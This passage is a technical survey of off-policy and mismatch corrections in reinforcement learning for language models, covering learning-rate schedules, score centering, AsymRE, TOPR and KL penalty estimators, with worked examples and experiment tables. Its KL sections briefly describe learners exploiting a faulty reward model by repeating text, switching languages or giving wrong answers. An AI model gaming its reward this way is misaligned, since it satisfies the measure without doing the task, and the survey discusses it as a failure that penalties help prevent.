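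*Beyond Precision* (February 2026) argues that mismatch is better understood as an optimisation problem. Its experiments trained base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, making one update per batch. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the smaller model's accuracy collapsed at around step 300, as the measured mismatch rose. The size of the gradient had also been growing, although the useful part of it should shrink as the model fits its data. The paper concludes that noise made up a growing share of the gradient.

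Lowering the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, even though the software and number format were the same. The paper suggests that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where a slight rounding difference changes the probabilities a lot. If so, the mismatch grows because of how the model is trained, and smaller updates can prevent this. Part of the difference between the runs could be that the slower one had moved less far from its starting point, though the paper notes that the slower run's curve was not just a stretched copy of the faster one's.

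The schedule lowers the learning rate only when trouble seems likely, because a low rate from the start would waste time. The warning sign is a sudden increase in answer length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which came at around step 100 in both models. The upper bound on the gradient error, like the one for token weights, grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length multiplies the bound by nine. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value, with each interval about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurred.

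| Model | Surge | Halving interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Step 110 | 125 steps | Stable |
| 4B | Step 110 | 204 steps | Stable, slightly better |
| 4B | Step 110 | 250 steps | Collapsed later |
| 8B | Step 90 | 160 steps | Best result |
| 8B | Step 90 | 204 steps | Accuracy on AIME declined |

The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and a run with masked importance sampling, both of which collapsed without it. It needs no software changes and adds no computation to a step. However, the factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, which belong to one family, so it is a rule of thumb that needs testing on other models. The timing also has to be fairly accurate, since an interval of 250 steps was too long for the smaller model.

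### Whether the two accounts conflict

The VeXact runs show that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse without a special schedule, and the *Beyond Precision* runs show that smaller steps can prevent one even while the mismatch remains. Both findings make sense if mismatch distorts the updates, and large distorted updates move the weights to where the mismatch is worse. Removing the mismatch or taking smaller steps would then break this feedback loop and stabilise training. The perturbation method of Ye and colleagues relies on a similar idea, training under artificial noise so that small disturbances matter less.

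A lower learning rate might not be enough by itself. In the bound on progress per step, the penalty for noise shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so a rate ten times lower cuts it a hundredfold but cuts the useful progress and the bias caused by mismatch only tenfold. If the bias were large enough to point the update the wrong way, smaller steps would only slow the decline. The schedule therefore works best if it also keeps the mismatch from growing, as it did in these experiments.

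The disagreement is over which cause is more fundamental, and *Beyond Precision* reports evidence against its own stronger claim. Token-level TIS alone prevented the collapse at the full learning rate, although adding the schedule raised accuracy further. TIS caps large mismatch ratios but does not reduce the learning rate, so the step size was not enough to cause the collapse without uncorrected mismatch. The FP16 result does not settle the question, because FP16 reduces mismatch without removing it.

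A more direct test would be to train the 4-billion-parameter model with exact software at the constant learning rate that made it collapse. If it no longer collapsed, mismatch would be a necessary part of the cause. If it still collapsed, noisy optimisation would be enough to explain the collapse. The VeXact runs are evidence for the first outcome, but they used other models and did not vary the learning rate.

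Some evidence also suggests that training can tolerate a small mismatch. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards and subtracted the gap between the two programs' probabilities from each token's advantage. This prevented collapse but slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Penalising only gaps above a threshold worked better, as long as the threshold was not too loose. The penalty slowed learning because it made the model trade reward against agreement between the programs. Exact software avoids this trade-off because it brings the programs into agreement without adding anything to the objective.

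## Baselines, negative samples and score centering

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged when the learner generates its own rollouts, but when another policy generates them, the baseline pushes the learner towards or away from that policy. Score centering, introduced in September 2026, cancels this push without importance weights. It works well with heavily distorted inference software, but with very stale rollouts it works better alongside importance weights or a KL penalty. For a closely related reason, bad answers are useful in ordinary training but dangerous in a fixed set of old rollouts. All the experiments below used verifiable rewards.

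### How a baseline changes the update

In the two-token example, the learner chooses A with probability 0.9 and the behaviour policy chooses it with probability 0.8. Suppose the learner has a single parameter, the logit $z$, with $\pi(A)=\sigma(z)$. The score is then $1-\pi(A)=0.1$ for A and $-\pi(A)=-0.9$ for B. If every answer earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero.

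| Tokens and weights | Calculation | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| From the learner | 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(−0.9) | 0 |
| From the behaviour policy, no weights | 0.8(0.1) + 0.2(−0.9) | −0.10 |
| From the behaviour policy, full importance weights | 0.8(1.125)(0.1) + 0.2(0.5)(−0.9) | 0 |
| From the behaviour policy, weights capped at 1 | 0.8(1)(0.1) + 0.2(0.5)(−0.9) | −0.01 |

Without importance weights, the update lowers the logit and moves the learner's probability from 0.9 towards the behaviour policy's 0.8, although neither token is better than the other. Full importance weights remove this effect, and capping them restores a tenth of it.

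Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward subtracts $b\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\log\pi]$ from the unweighted update. This average score is −0.10 in the example, so a baseline of 1 cancels the push and a baseline of 2 reverses it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same effect as a KL divergence. Subtracting $b$ adds $-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss, so a positive baseline drives the learner away from the behaviour policy and a negative one pulls it closer.

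The effect could be large with a learned reward model, because its training loss determines only the differences between scores and leaves their overall level arbitrary. If every answer scored 10.5, the push in the example would be −1.05. Subtracting the average score would remove the push in this example, but some of it remains in longer answers.

### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin derive the push for a token at any position. Fix a prefix, and let $s_t=\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ be the score of the next token and $\bar s=\sum_v\mu(v)\nabla\log\pi(v)$ its average under the behaviour policy. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

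$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s_t]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,s_t)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

Only the signal depends on which tokens led to high rewards. The drift depends on the average reward after the prefix, and its direction $\bar s$ is the one that supervised training would follow to imitate the behaviour policy. The drift therefore moves the learner towards the behaviour policy if the average reward is positive and away from it if the average is negative.

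Imitating a fixed model is harmless because the learner eventually matches it and stops. But in reinforcement learning, the inference software keeps receiving the learner's new weights. If low-precision arithmetic distorts the probabilities in the same way each time, the learner moves towards the distorted probabilities, and the arithmetic then distorts the next copy again. Marek and Ryabinin argue that this feedback loop explains why a small numerical mismatch can ruin a reinforcement learning run, even though supervised training on text from a completely different model is stable.

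Subtracting the group mean shrinks the drift but does not remove it. The advantages for a prompt sum to zero over its rollouts, but their average after a given prefix usually isn't zero. Once an answer contains a serious mistake, most continuations fail and the expected advantage is negative. The update then pushes the learner away from the behaviour policy at every later token, including tokens that have no effect on the reward. An exact value function would give the right baseline for each prefix but would require another network.

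### Subtracting the expected score

Score centering replaces $s_t$ with $s_t-\bar s$. In the example, subtracting −0.10 changes the scores from 0.1 and −0.9 to 0.2 and −0.8. With a constant reward of 1, the average update is now 0.8(0.2) + 0.2(−0.8) = 0. The correction is the same whichever token the behaviour policy sampled, so sampling a rare token cannot make it very large. On-policy, $\bar s$ is zero, so centering changes nothing.

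Centering doesn't fully recover the on-policy update, because it still averages the signal over the behaviour policy's tokens. If only A earns a reward of 1, the on-policy update is 0.9(0.1) = 0.09, but centering gives 0.8(0.2) = 0.16, which is in the right direction but too large. One can combine the two corrections by weighting the scores first and then subtracting the average weighted score. With weights capped at 1, this gives 0.8(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.088, close to the on-policy value.

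Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the behaviour policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3 models have about 152,000 tokens, so this takes 608 kilobytes per position in 32-bit numbers. A batch of 1,024 rollouts, each 32,000 tokens long, would need about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the $k$ most probable tokens, usually 128, and assume that the rest have the same relative probabilities as under the learner. Let $H$ be the stored set and $\kappa$ the behaviour policy's total probability outside $H$ divided by the learner's. The learner's scores average to zero over the full vocabulary, so the part outside $H$ is minus the part inside, and the estimate needs only the stored tokens:

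$$\bar s\approx\sum_{v\in H}\big(\mu(v)-\kappa\,\pi(v)\big)\nabla\log\pi(v).$$

If each stored entry takes eight bytes, the batch needs about 34 gigabytes. Run times were within 1% of those of uncorrected runs. Storing 32 or 128 tokens worked as well as using the full vocabulary in every setting tested, although most of the 30-billion-parameter runs in that comparison used one random seed.

### Tests with low-precision and stale samplers

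Marek and Ryabinin added each correction separately to the same algorithm, REINFORCE with group-centred rewards and one update per batch. They used published or default thresholds without tuning them. Most runs trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on Countdown, with three seeds per method.

One test added fixed random noise to the weights used for sampling. With the least noise, score centering, truncated importance sampling (TIS) and masked importance sampling (MIS) all worked well. TIS collapsed around step 180 with more noise and around step 40 at the highest noise level. Only score centering, alone or combined with TIS or MIS, remained stable at that level. The methods ranked similarly with an 8-bit sampler.

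When the sampler received new weights only once every 64 steps, however, centering combined with TIS or MIS did better than centering alone, as one would expect if the learner had moved far enough for the signal to need correcting too. PPO and DAPO also did not collapse with these stale weights, but they did under noise and 8-bit sampling, which cause a kind of mismatch that clipping was not designed for.

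The larger experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, with up to 1,024 tokens per rollout. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, REINFORCE needed no correction and reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler also stored its key-value cache (the record of earlier tokens that attention uses) in 4-bit floating point, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering and TIS effectively tied at 52% and 51%. In the harshest setting, where the sampler used 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, TIS reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

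The two harsher comparisons used four or five seeds for centering and three or four for TIS, but only one for most other methods. They are good evidence that drift causes collapse under severe distortion, since removing it was enough to keep training stable. They are weaker evidence for replacing TIS in a well-built system. Marek and Ryabinin treat short runs with a severe mismatch as a stand-in for long runs with a mild one, reasoning that drift accumulates, but they did not test such long runs.

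### Why centering alone can fail

The signal left after centering still depends on prefixes and continuations from the behaviour policy, a limitation it shares with token-level importance weights. Bai and colleagues explain that this matters most when one action changes which actions are possible later. In the survival game Crafter, for example, collecting a resource may be worth little under a behaviour policy that rarely uses it, but a lot to a learner that has found a use for it.

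Their method, Regularized Score Centering (RSC), adds a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ at each sampled prefix. Unlike InstructGPT's penalty, this one keeps the learner near the policy that generated the current rollouts. The anchor moves whenever the sampler receives new weights. For a token with weight $w_t$ and advantage $A$, the update is

$$A\big(w_t s_t-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w s]\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho\log\rho\;s],$$

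where $\rho$ is the importance ratio, and $w$ is either 1 or the ratio capped at 2. The controlled experiments also cap the ratio in the penalty at 2. The penalty opposes further increases in the probability of tokens that the learner already favours more than the behaviour policy does.

Bai and colleagues prove that the penalty also helps repeated rounds of training. Their target is for one answer from the trained model to earn a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best of $N$ answers from the starting model. With the penalty, the number of rounds their analysis requires grows as $\log(N/\epsilon)$, regardless of answer length. Without it, the number also grows in proportion to the length. These guarantees use $\beta=2$, but the experiments used 0.01 or 0.001, so the guarantees explain why a penalty might help without predicting how well the tested settings should work.

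Bai and colleagues also question the top-$k$ approximation. They estimated $\bar s$ by drawing extra tokens from the behaviour policy at each prefix. This estimate is unbiased and needs no extra rollouts, and every version of it led to a higher final evaluation score than storing the top 128 tokens. They ran three seeds on Countdown but only one on mathematics, where they used a 32-billion-parameter model. The Countdown result conflicts with Marek and Ryabinin's finding for a similar model, task and degree of staleness, and the cause is unclear.

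### Results for Regularized Score Centering

The benefit of the penalty depended strongly on the task and the staleness. Bai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model on mathematics, updating the sampler every 64 steps, and the penalty changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point. On Countdown with a similar delay, RSC with TIS ended about 65 percentage points above centering alone. Both comparisons used three seeds.

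The next table gives final scores on six interactive tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. The sampler again received new weights every 64 updates. WebShop simulates online shopping, TextWorld is a text-based cooking game, AppWorld has the model operate apps, and BabyAI has it navigate and move objects. Craftax is a survival game like Crafter. "SC" stands for score centering.

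| Task | Decoupled PPO | SC | SC + TIS | RSC | RSC + TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 74.81 | 41.42 | 52.21 | 60.46 | 74.80 |
| TextWorld | 99.73 | 99.06 | 92.14 | 95.29 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld | 9.36 | 12.28 | 12.28 | 11.11 | 14.04 |
| BabyAI | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 7.32 | 18.06 |
| Crafter | 9.34 | 1.12 | 3.27 | 0.94 | 14.21 |
| Craftax | 4.04 | 1.58 | 3.20 | 1.46 | 4.71 |

RSC with TIS had the highest average on five tasks and tied with decoupled PPO on WebShop. The gains on BabyAI and Crafter are large, but the 1.8-point lead on AppWorld is no bigger than the variation between seeds. The penalty did not help reliably without TIS, since RSC then scored below plain centering on four of the six tasks. None of the compared methods used TIS and the penalty without centering, so the table doesn't show how much centering contributed to the best results.

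Bai and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix software, using fully asynchronous rollouts. The scores below are success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Each score comes from a single training seed.

| Learning rate | TIS | SC | SC + TIS | RSC | RSC + TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.3% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 51.5% | 21.1% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 54.5% |

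At the higher learning rate, plain TIS beat both versions of centering without the penalty. Adding the penalty to centering with TIS raised the score by 18 points at this rate but lowered it by 4 at the lower rate. This fits the idea that the penalty helps most when the learner moves far from the behaviour policy, but single runs are not enough to establish it. The best result overall still came from the lower learning rate.

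### Negative samples offline and online

Marek and Ryabinin also tested how the sign of the reward affects stability, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown. They compared rewards of 1 and 0, rewards of 0 and −1, and group-centred rewards, which are positive for some answers and negative for others. When the sampler never received new weights, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training. When the sampler did receive new weights during training, they were the least stable, and group-centred rewards were the most stable.

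Negative rewards are dangerous offline because a log-probability has no lower limit. Suppose the data always contain 80% A and 20% B, and only B earns a reward, of −1. The unweighted update to A's logit is $0.2\,\pi(A)$, which approaches 0.2 as B becomes rarer under the learner, so training keeps raising the logit indefinitely. On-policy, the update is $\pi(B)\,\pi(A)$, which fades as the learner stops producing B. Positive rewards do not cause this problem offline. If only A earns a reward, of 1, the update is $0.8\,(1-\pi(A))$, which falls to zero as $\pi(A)$ approaches 1.

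In a language model, continually lowering the probability of a bad answer can also damage good answers, because they share some of the same weights. Online training largely avoids this, because the sampler soon stops producing answers that training has made improbable. Negative samples then show the model's current mistakes, and balancing them against positive samples reduces drift.

*ASymPO* (2026) explains that this balance can also fail in asynchronous training without the behaviour policy's probabilities. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but the loss multiplies each one by a log-probability. If the bad answers have become much less probable than the good ones, their terms are larger in magnitude and no longer cancel those of the good answers.

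### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) reduces the influence of bad answers by lowering the baseline. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) use the unweighted update $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(R-V)\nabla\log\pi]$ and set the baseline $V$ slightly below $V^\mu$, the average reward under the behaviour policy. If rewards are 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 removes failures from the update, while a baseline of 1 removes successes. They argue that a learner has less to gain from another policy's failures, since it might not have made those mistakes itself.

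They analyse a simplified policy with a separate logit for each possible answer, trained until it stops changing. If $V<V^\mu$, its final probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(R(y)-V)-\tau,\,0\big)}{V^\mu-V},$$

where $\tau$ is the value that makes them sum to 1. Suppose the behaviour policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. With rewards of 0 and 1, $V^\mu$ is 0.5. A baseline of 0 leads to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the correct answers, and a baseline of 0.4 leads to 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.5, only the more common correct answer survives, although the other is just as good.

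In general, raising the baseline reduces the variety of answers, and once it reaches $V^\mu$ the policy usually keeps only one answer. Below that point, repeated rounds of training and resampling never lower the expected reward. They reach the best possible reward only if the baseline is low enough, because a higher baseline can eliminate the best answer early. A very low baseline is safer but slows learning.

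Arnal and colleagues first tested this on a choice among 100 options with random rewards, where $V^\mu$ was about 0.54. Once the baseline reached that value, the policy settled on a single option, and further rounds could not recover the better ones. They then trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, and the sampler received new weights every 250 steps. Accuracy improved as the baseline approached the group mean from below, but training collapsed once it reached the mean. This happened in all seven Llama 8B runs, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. They suggest that shift as a starting point. It also compared well with GRPO in this setting, though they consider the comparison preliminary.

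Lei and colleagues later tested AsymRE at a lag of 32 to 47 updates. It averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO and 56.8% for CISPO. It beat GRPO on four of the benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but did worse on the three competition sets. AsymRE therefore seems useful mainly as a simple safeguard when importance ratios are unavailable.

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\bar s$ to the update, which is a supervised pull towards the behaviour policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes this as regularisation by imitating an older version of the model. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) interpret the pull as pessimism, or caution about answers that the data barely cover. They prove that, with a KL penalty to a reference policy, the lowered baseline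 lets the learner compete with any policy that the data cover well. Without lowering the baseline, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the learner might become. They also show when a group-mean baseline leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

AsymRE thus deliberately adds the kind of drift that score centering removes. The two approaches are probably compatible because the behaviour policy differed between the experiments. Arnal and colleagues held it fixed for 250 updates, so it was a stable anchor. Marek and Ryabinin's low-precision samplers reproduced the same distortion after every update, so imitating them made the error accumulate.

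### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) applies importance weights only to bad answers, to limit the damage they cause. Each method in the following table multiplies the update for a whole answer by a weight based on that answer's ratio $\rho(y)$.

| Method | Weight if reward is positive | Weight if reward is negative | Objective has an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
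| Supervised training on successes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 | No |
| Importance sampling | $\rho(y)$ | $\rho(y)$ | Yes |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(\rho(y),1)$ | $\min(\rho(y),1)$ | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 | $\min(\rho(y),1)$ | Yes |

If a bad answer has become a hundred times less probable under the learner, TOPR multiplies its update by 0.01, so training pushes it down less strongly. A good answer whose probability has fallen by the same factor keeps its full weight, which lets the learner recover it quickly. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight on bad answers can fall to zero. With any positive minimum weight, training could raise the objective without limit by making those answers less and less probable.

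"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" tested its method, TOPR, with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, generating 16 answers per training question and making one pass through this fixed dataset. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed and ended with mostly unusable answers. PPO stopped improving because most answers moved outside its clipping range. TOPR reached higher accuracy than REINFORCE, PPO and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It also did better than training on the correct answers alone, so the incorrect answers were useful even in offline training.

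The best balance between good and bad answers was surprisingly negative. If a fraction $p$ of answers are correct, a baseline $c$ gives them this share of the total weight before truncation:

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}.$$

With half the answers correct, a baseline of 0.6 turns the rewards into 0.4 and −1.6, so $\tilde p$ is 20%. Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when $\tilde p$ was about 10% to 20%. In this example the best baseline is well above the average reward of 0, whereas AsymRE needs a baseline below the average. The difference makes sense because TOPR reduces the weight of bad answers as they become improbable, so it can safely emphasise them at the start.

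Le Roux and colleagues also changed the balance of correct and incorrect answers through sampling. For each problem, they kept only the first correct answer out of 64 and filled the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce.

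TOPR's advantage over simpler importance weights was smaller. Truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak accuracy, although TOPR did better when good answers had little weight. Ordinary importance sampling matched TOPR under the default settings, which limited the size of each gradient and used data with only about 33% bad answers. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the gradient limit from 1 to 100 and the share of bad answers to 60%, ordinary importance sampling made the model worse, and its rate of unusable answers rose from 12% before training to 31%. TOPR still improved on the starting model under these settings.

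These tests used either a fixed dataset or several rounds with a new dataset each time, and limited answers to 512 tokens. They do not show that TOPR can handle a distorted sampler in continuous online training. Because TOPR leaves positive rewards unweighted, it would keep the full drift of −0.10 in the two-token example. In Marek and Ryabinin's harshest test of the 30-billion-parameter model, TOPR was among the methods that ended below 5% accuracy, though this result comes from a single run.

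## KL penalties

The KL penalty in RLHF usually keeps the learner near the frozen reference policy, which limits how much it can exploit a faulty reward model. The penalty's effect depends on how the training code estimates the divergence and where it adds the estimate. One common version has no effect on average, and another can push the learner further from the reference. Many developers drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable. With a learned reward model, the learner's total distance from the reference still has to be limited, though stopping training early may achieve this without a penalty.

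### A fixed reference or a recent policy

A penalty towards a recent policy limits the size of each step. Regularized Score Centering uses such a penalty, and PPO's clipping has the same purpose. Neither limits how far the policy can move over many steps, because small steps add up. If a token can become 1.2 times as probable in each round, it can become six times as probable in ten rounds. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that the learner can therefore still exploit the reward model after enough rounds of clipped PPO updates.

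A penalty towards a fixed reference instead limits the policy's total distance from that reference. The reference writes fluent text and has abilities that the reward model does not measure, so staying near it helps preserve those abilities. Lambert reports that this penalty was still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF in 2026. Models that over-optimise their reward may repeat text, switch languages, or write readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers.

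### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the objective with a KL penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

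$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the reference policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy chooses B 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, it chooses B 65% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$, almost always. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

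At InstructGPT's setting of $\beta=0.02$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability under the optimal policy by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The optimal policy is therefore probably very far from the reference, and the length of training may matter as much as $\beta$.

Rearranging the logarithm above shows that $r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ has the same value for every answer. Cao and colleagues use this to explain how a KL penalty can help with off-policy data. At the optimum, these penalised rewards are equal, so subtracting their group mean makes every advantage zero, and stale rollouts no longer change the policy, even without importance weights. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the best answers, and the advantages cannot all be zero unless the rewards are tied. Several regression losses also use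 the equality of the penalised rewards.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code cannot sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The estimates use $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the learner's. The next table shows the three usual estimators for the same reference and a learner that chooses A with probability 0.9, for which the true divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is 0.037.

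| Estimator | Formula | Value for A | Value for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log w$ | 0.118 | −0.693 | 0.037 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| k3 | $w-1-\log w$ | 0.007 | 0.307 | 0.037 |

k1 is correct on average, but it varies widely and is negative for some tokens. The code of AlpacaFarm, an RLHF project, raised negative values to zero. In this example, that would increase the average to 0.106, almost three times the true divergence.

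k3 is also correct on average, because $w$ averages 1 over the learner's own tokens. It is never negative, and its standard deviation here is 0.09, against 0.24 for k1. k2 has a similarly small spread but is slightly biased. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace k2 and k3 to a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper.

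### In the reward or in the loss

Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's KL penalty in the reward. In the usual implementation, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward at each token includes that token's share of the penalty, and the reward model's score is added at the last token. The code doesn't differentiate these values, so they affect the policy's update only through the policy gradient. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, and the training software differentiates the KL estimate directly.

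These two choices are not equivalent. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for a given token and how often the learner samples that token, so the full gradient of an estimator $k$ has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Putting $k$ in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. In the loss, the three estimators have the gradients

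$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi,\qquad \nabla k_2=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi,\qquad \nabla k_3=(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

The first is just the token's score, which averages zero on-policy, so k1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty. The second averages to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, called the reverse KL, which is the intended penalty. For the third, the 1 again averages to nothing, and the rest becomes

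$$-\sum_v\pi(v)\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{\pi(v)}\nabla\log\pi(v)=-\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

k3 correctly estimates the value of the reverse KL, but this is the gradient of the forward KL, which has the two policies swapped. Tang and Munos use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.

The following table gives the average gradients with respect to the logit of A. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers A's probability from 0.9 towards the reference's 0.8.

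| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.073 |
| k2 | 0.073 | −0.021 |
| k3 | 0.100 | −0.027 |

The correct value for the reverse KL is 0.073. Putting k3 in the reward gives the wrong sign, which pushes the learner further from the reference. The learner already produces B too rarely, but the k3 penalty is 0.307 for B and only 0.007 for A, so the learner is trained to produce B even less. k1 avoids this because its value for B is negative, which acts as a bonus.

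The forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policies are close, but they penalise different things when the policies are far apart. If the learner's probability of A rises to 0.99, the forward gradient is 0.19, about six times the reverse gradient of 0.032, so the forward KL does much more to keep the learner from abandoning B. If the learner instead raises a token's probability to 0.5 when the reference gives it only 0.0001, the reverse gradient is 2.3 and the forward gradient is only 0.5. The reverse KL therefore seems better for stopping a learner from exploiting a reward model with text that the reference would hardly ever write.

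The two penalties also have different optima. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward of 1 for B, the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 0.0002 under the reverse KL and 0.078 under the forward KL.

In longer answers there is another difference, since an early token can lead to later text that is far from the reference. The full gradient of the reverse KL for a whole answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

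which charges each token for the divergence at its own position and at all later ones. k1 in the reward gives this gradient. A loss computed separately at each token keeps only the terms with $s=t$, even if it uses k2.

### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos first trained Llama 3 8B on MATH with a verifiable reward. Putting k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given distance from the reference policy, regardless of $\beta$, as expected, since that penalty does nothing. Putting k3 in the loss gave a similar curve to using the correct gradient of the reverse KL, probably because the learner never moved far from the reference policy.

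They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL divergence. The policies started far apart, and k3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full gradient for whole answers reduced it faster.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3, using each in the reward and in the loss. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MATH with verifiable rewards, using on-policy rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Using k3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every value of $\beta$. Using k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, which they attribute to the noise it adds.

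The other two versions were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. With $\beta=0.05$, it scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics for the Qwen model, and 19% higher on college science questions, which were not part of the training. For the Llama model, the relative differences were 16% and 4%.

Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. Their results rule out k3 in the reward, but the comparison between the two stable versions, k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward, is harder to interpret. Moving from the first to the second changes the direction of the KL and also penalizes tokens for divergence later in the sequence, so the same $\beta$ may be a stronger or weaker penalty.

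Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, instead recommend a token-level penalty in the loss for reasoning models and agents. They argue that penalizing each token for all later divergence is unhelpful when reasoning is long, especially if the reward is reliable. Their main evidence is a comparison on question answering with a search engine, where WARP, a method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% and GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP is a separate training method, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Answer length could also explain part of the disagreement between the two recommendations, since the sum over later tokens becomes noisier as answers grow.

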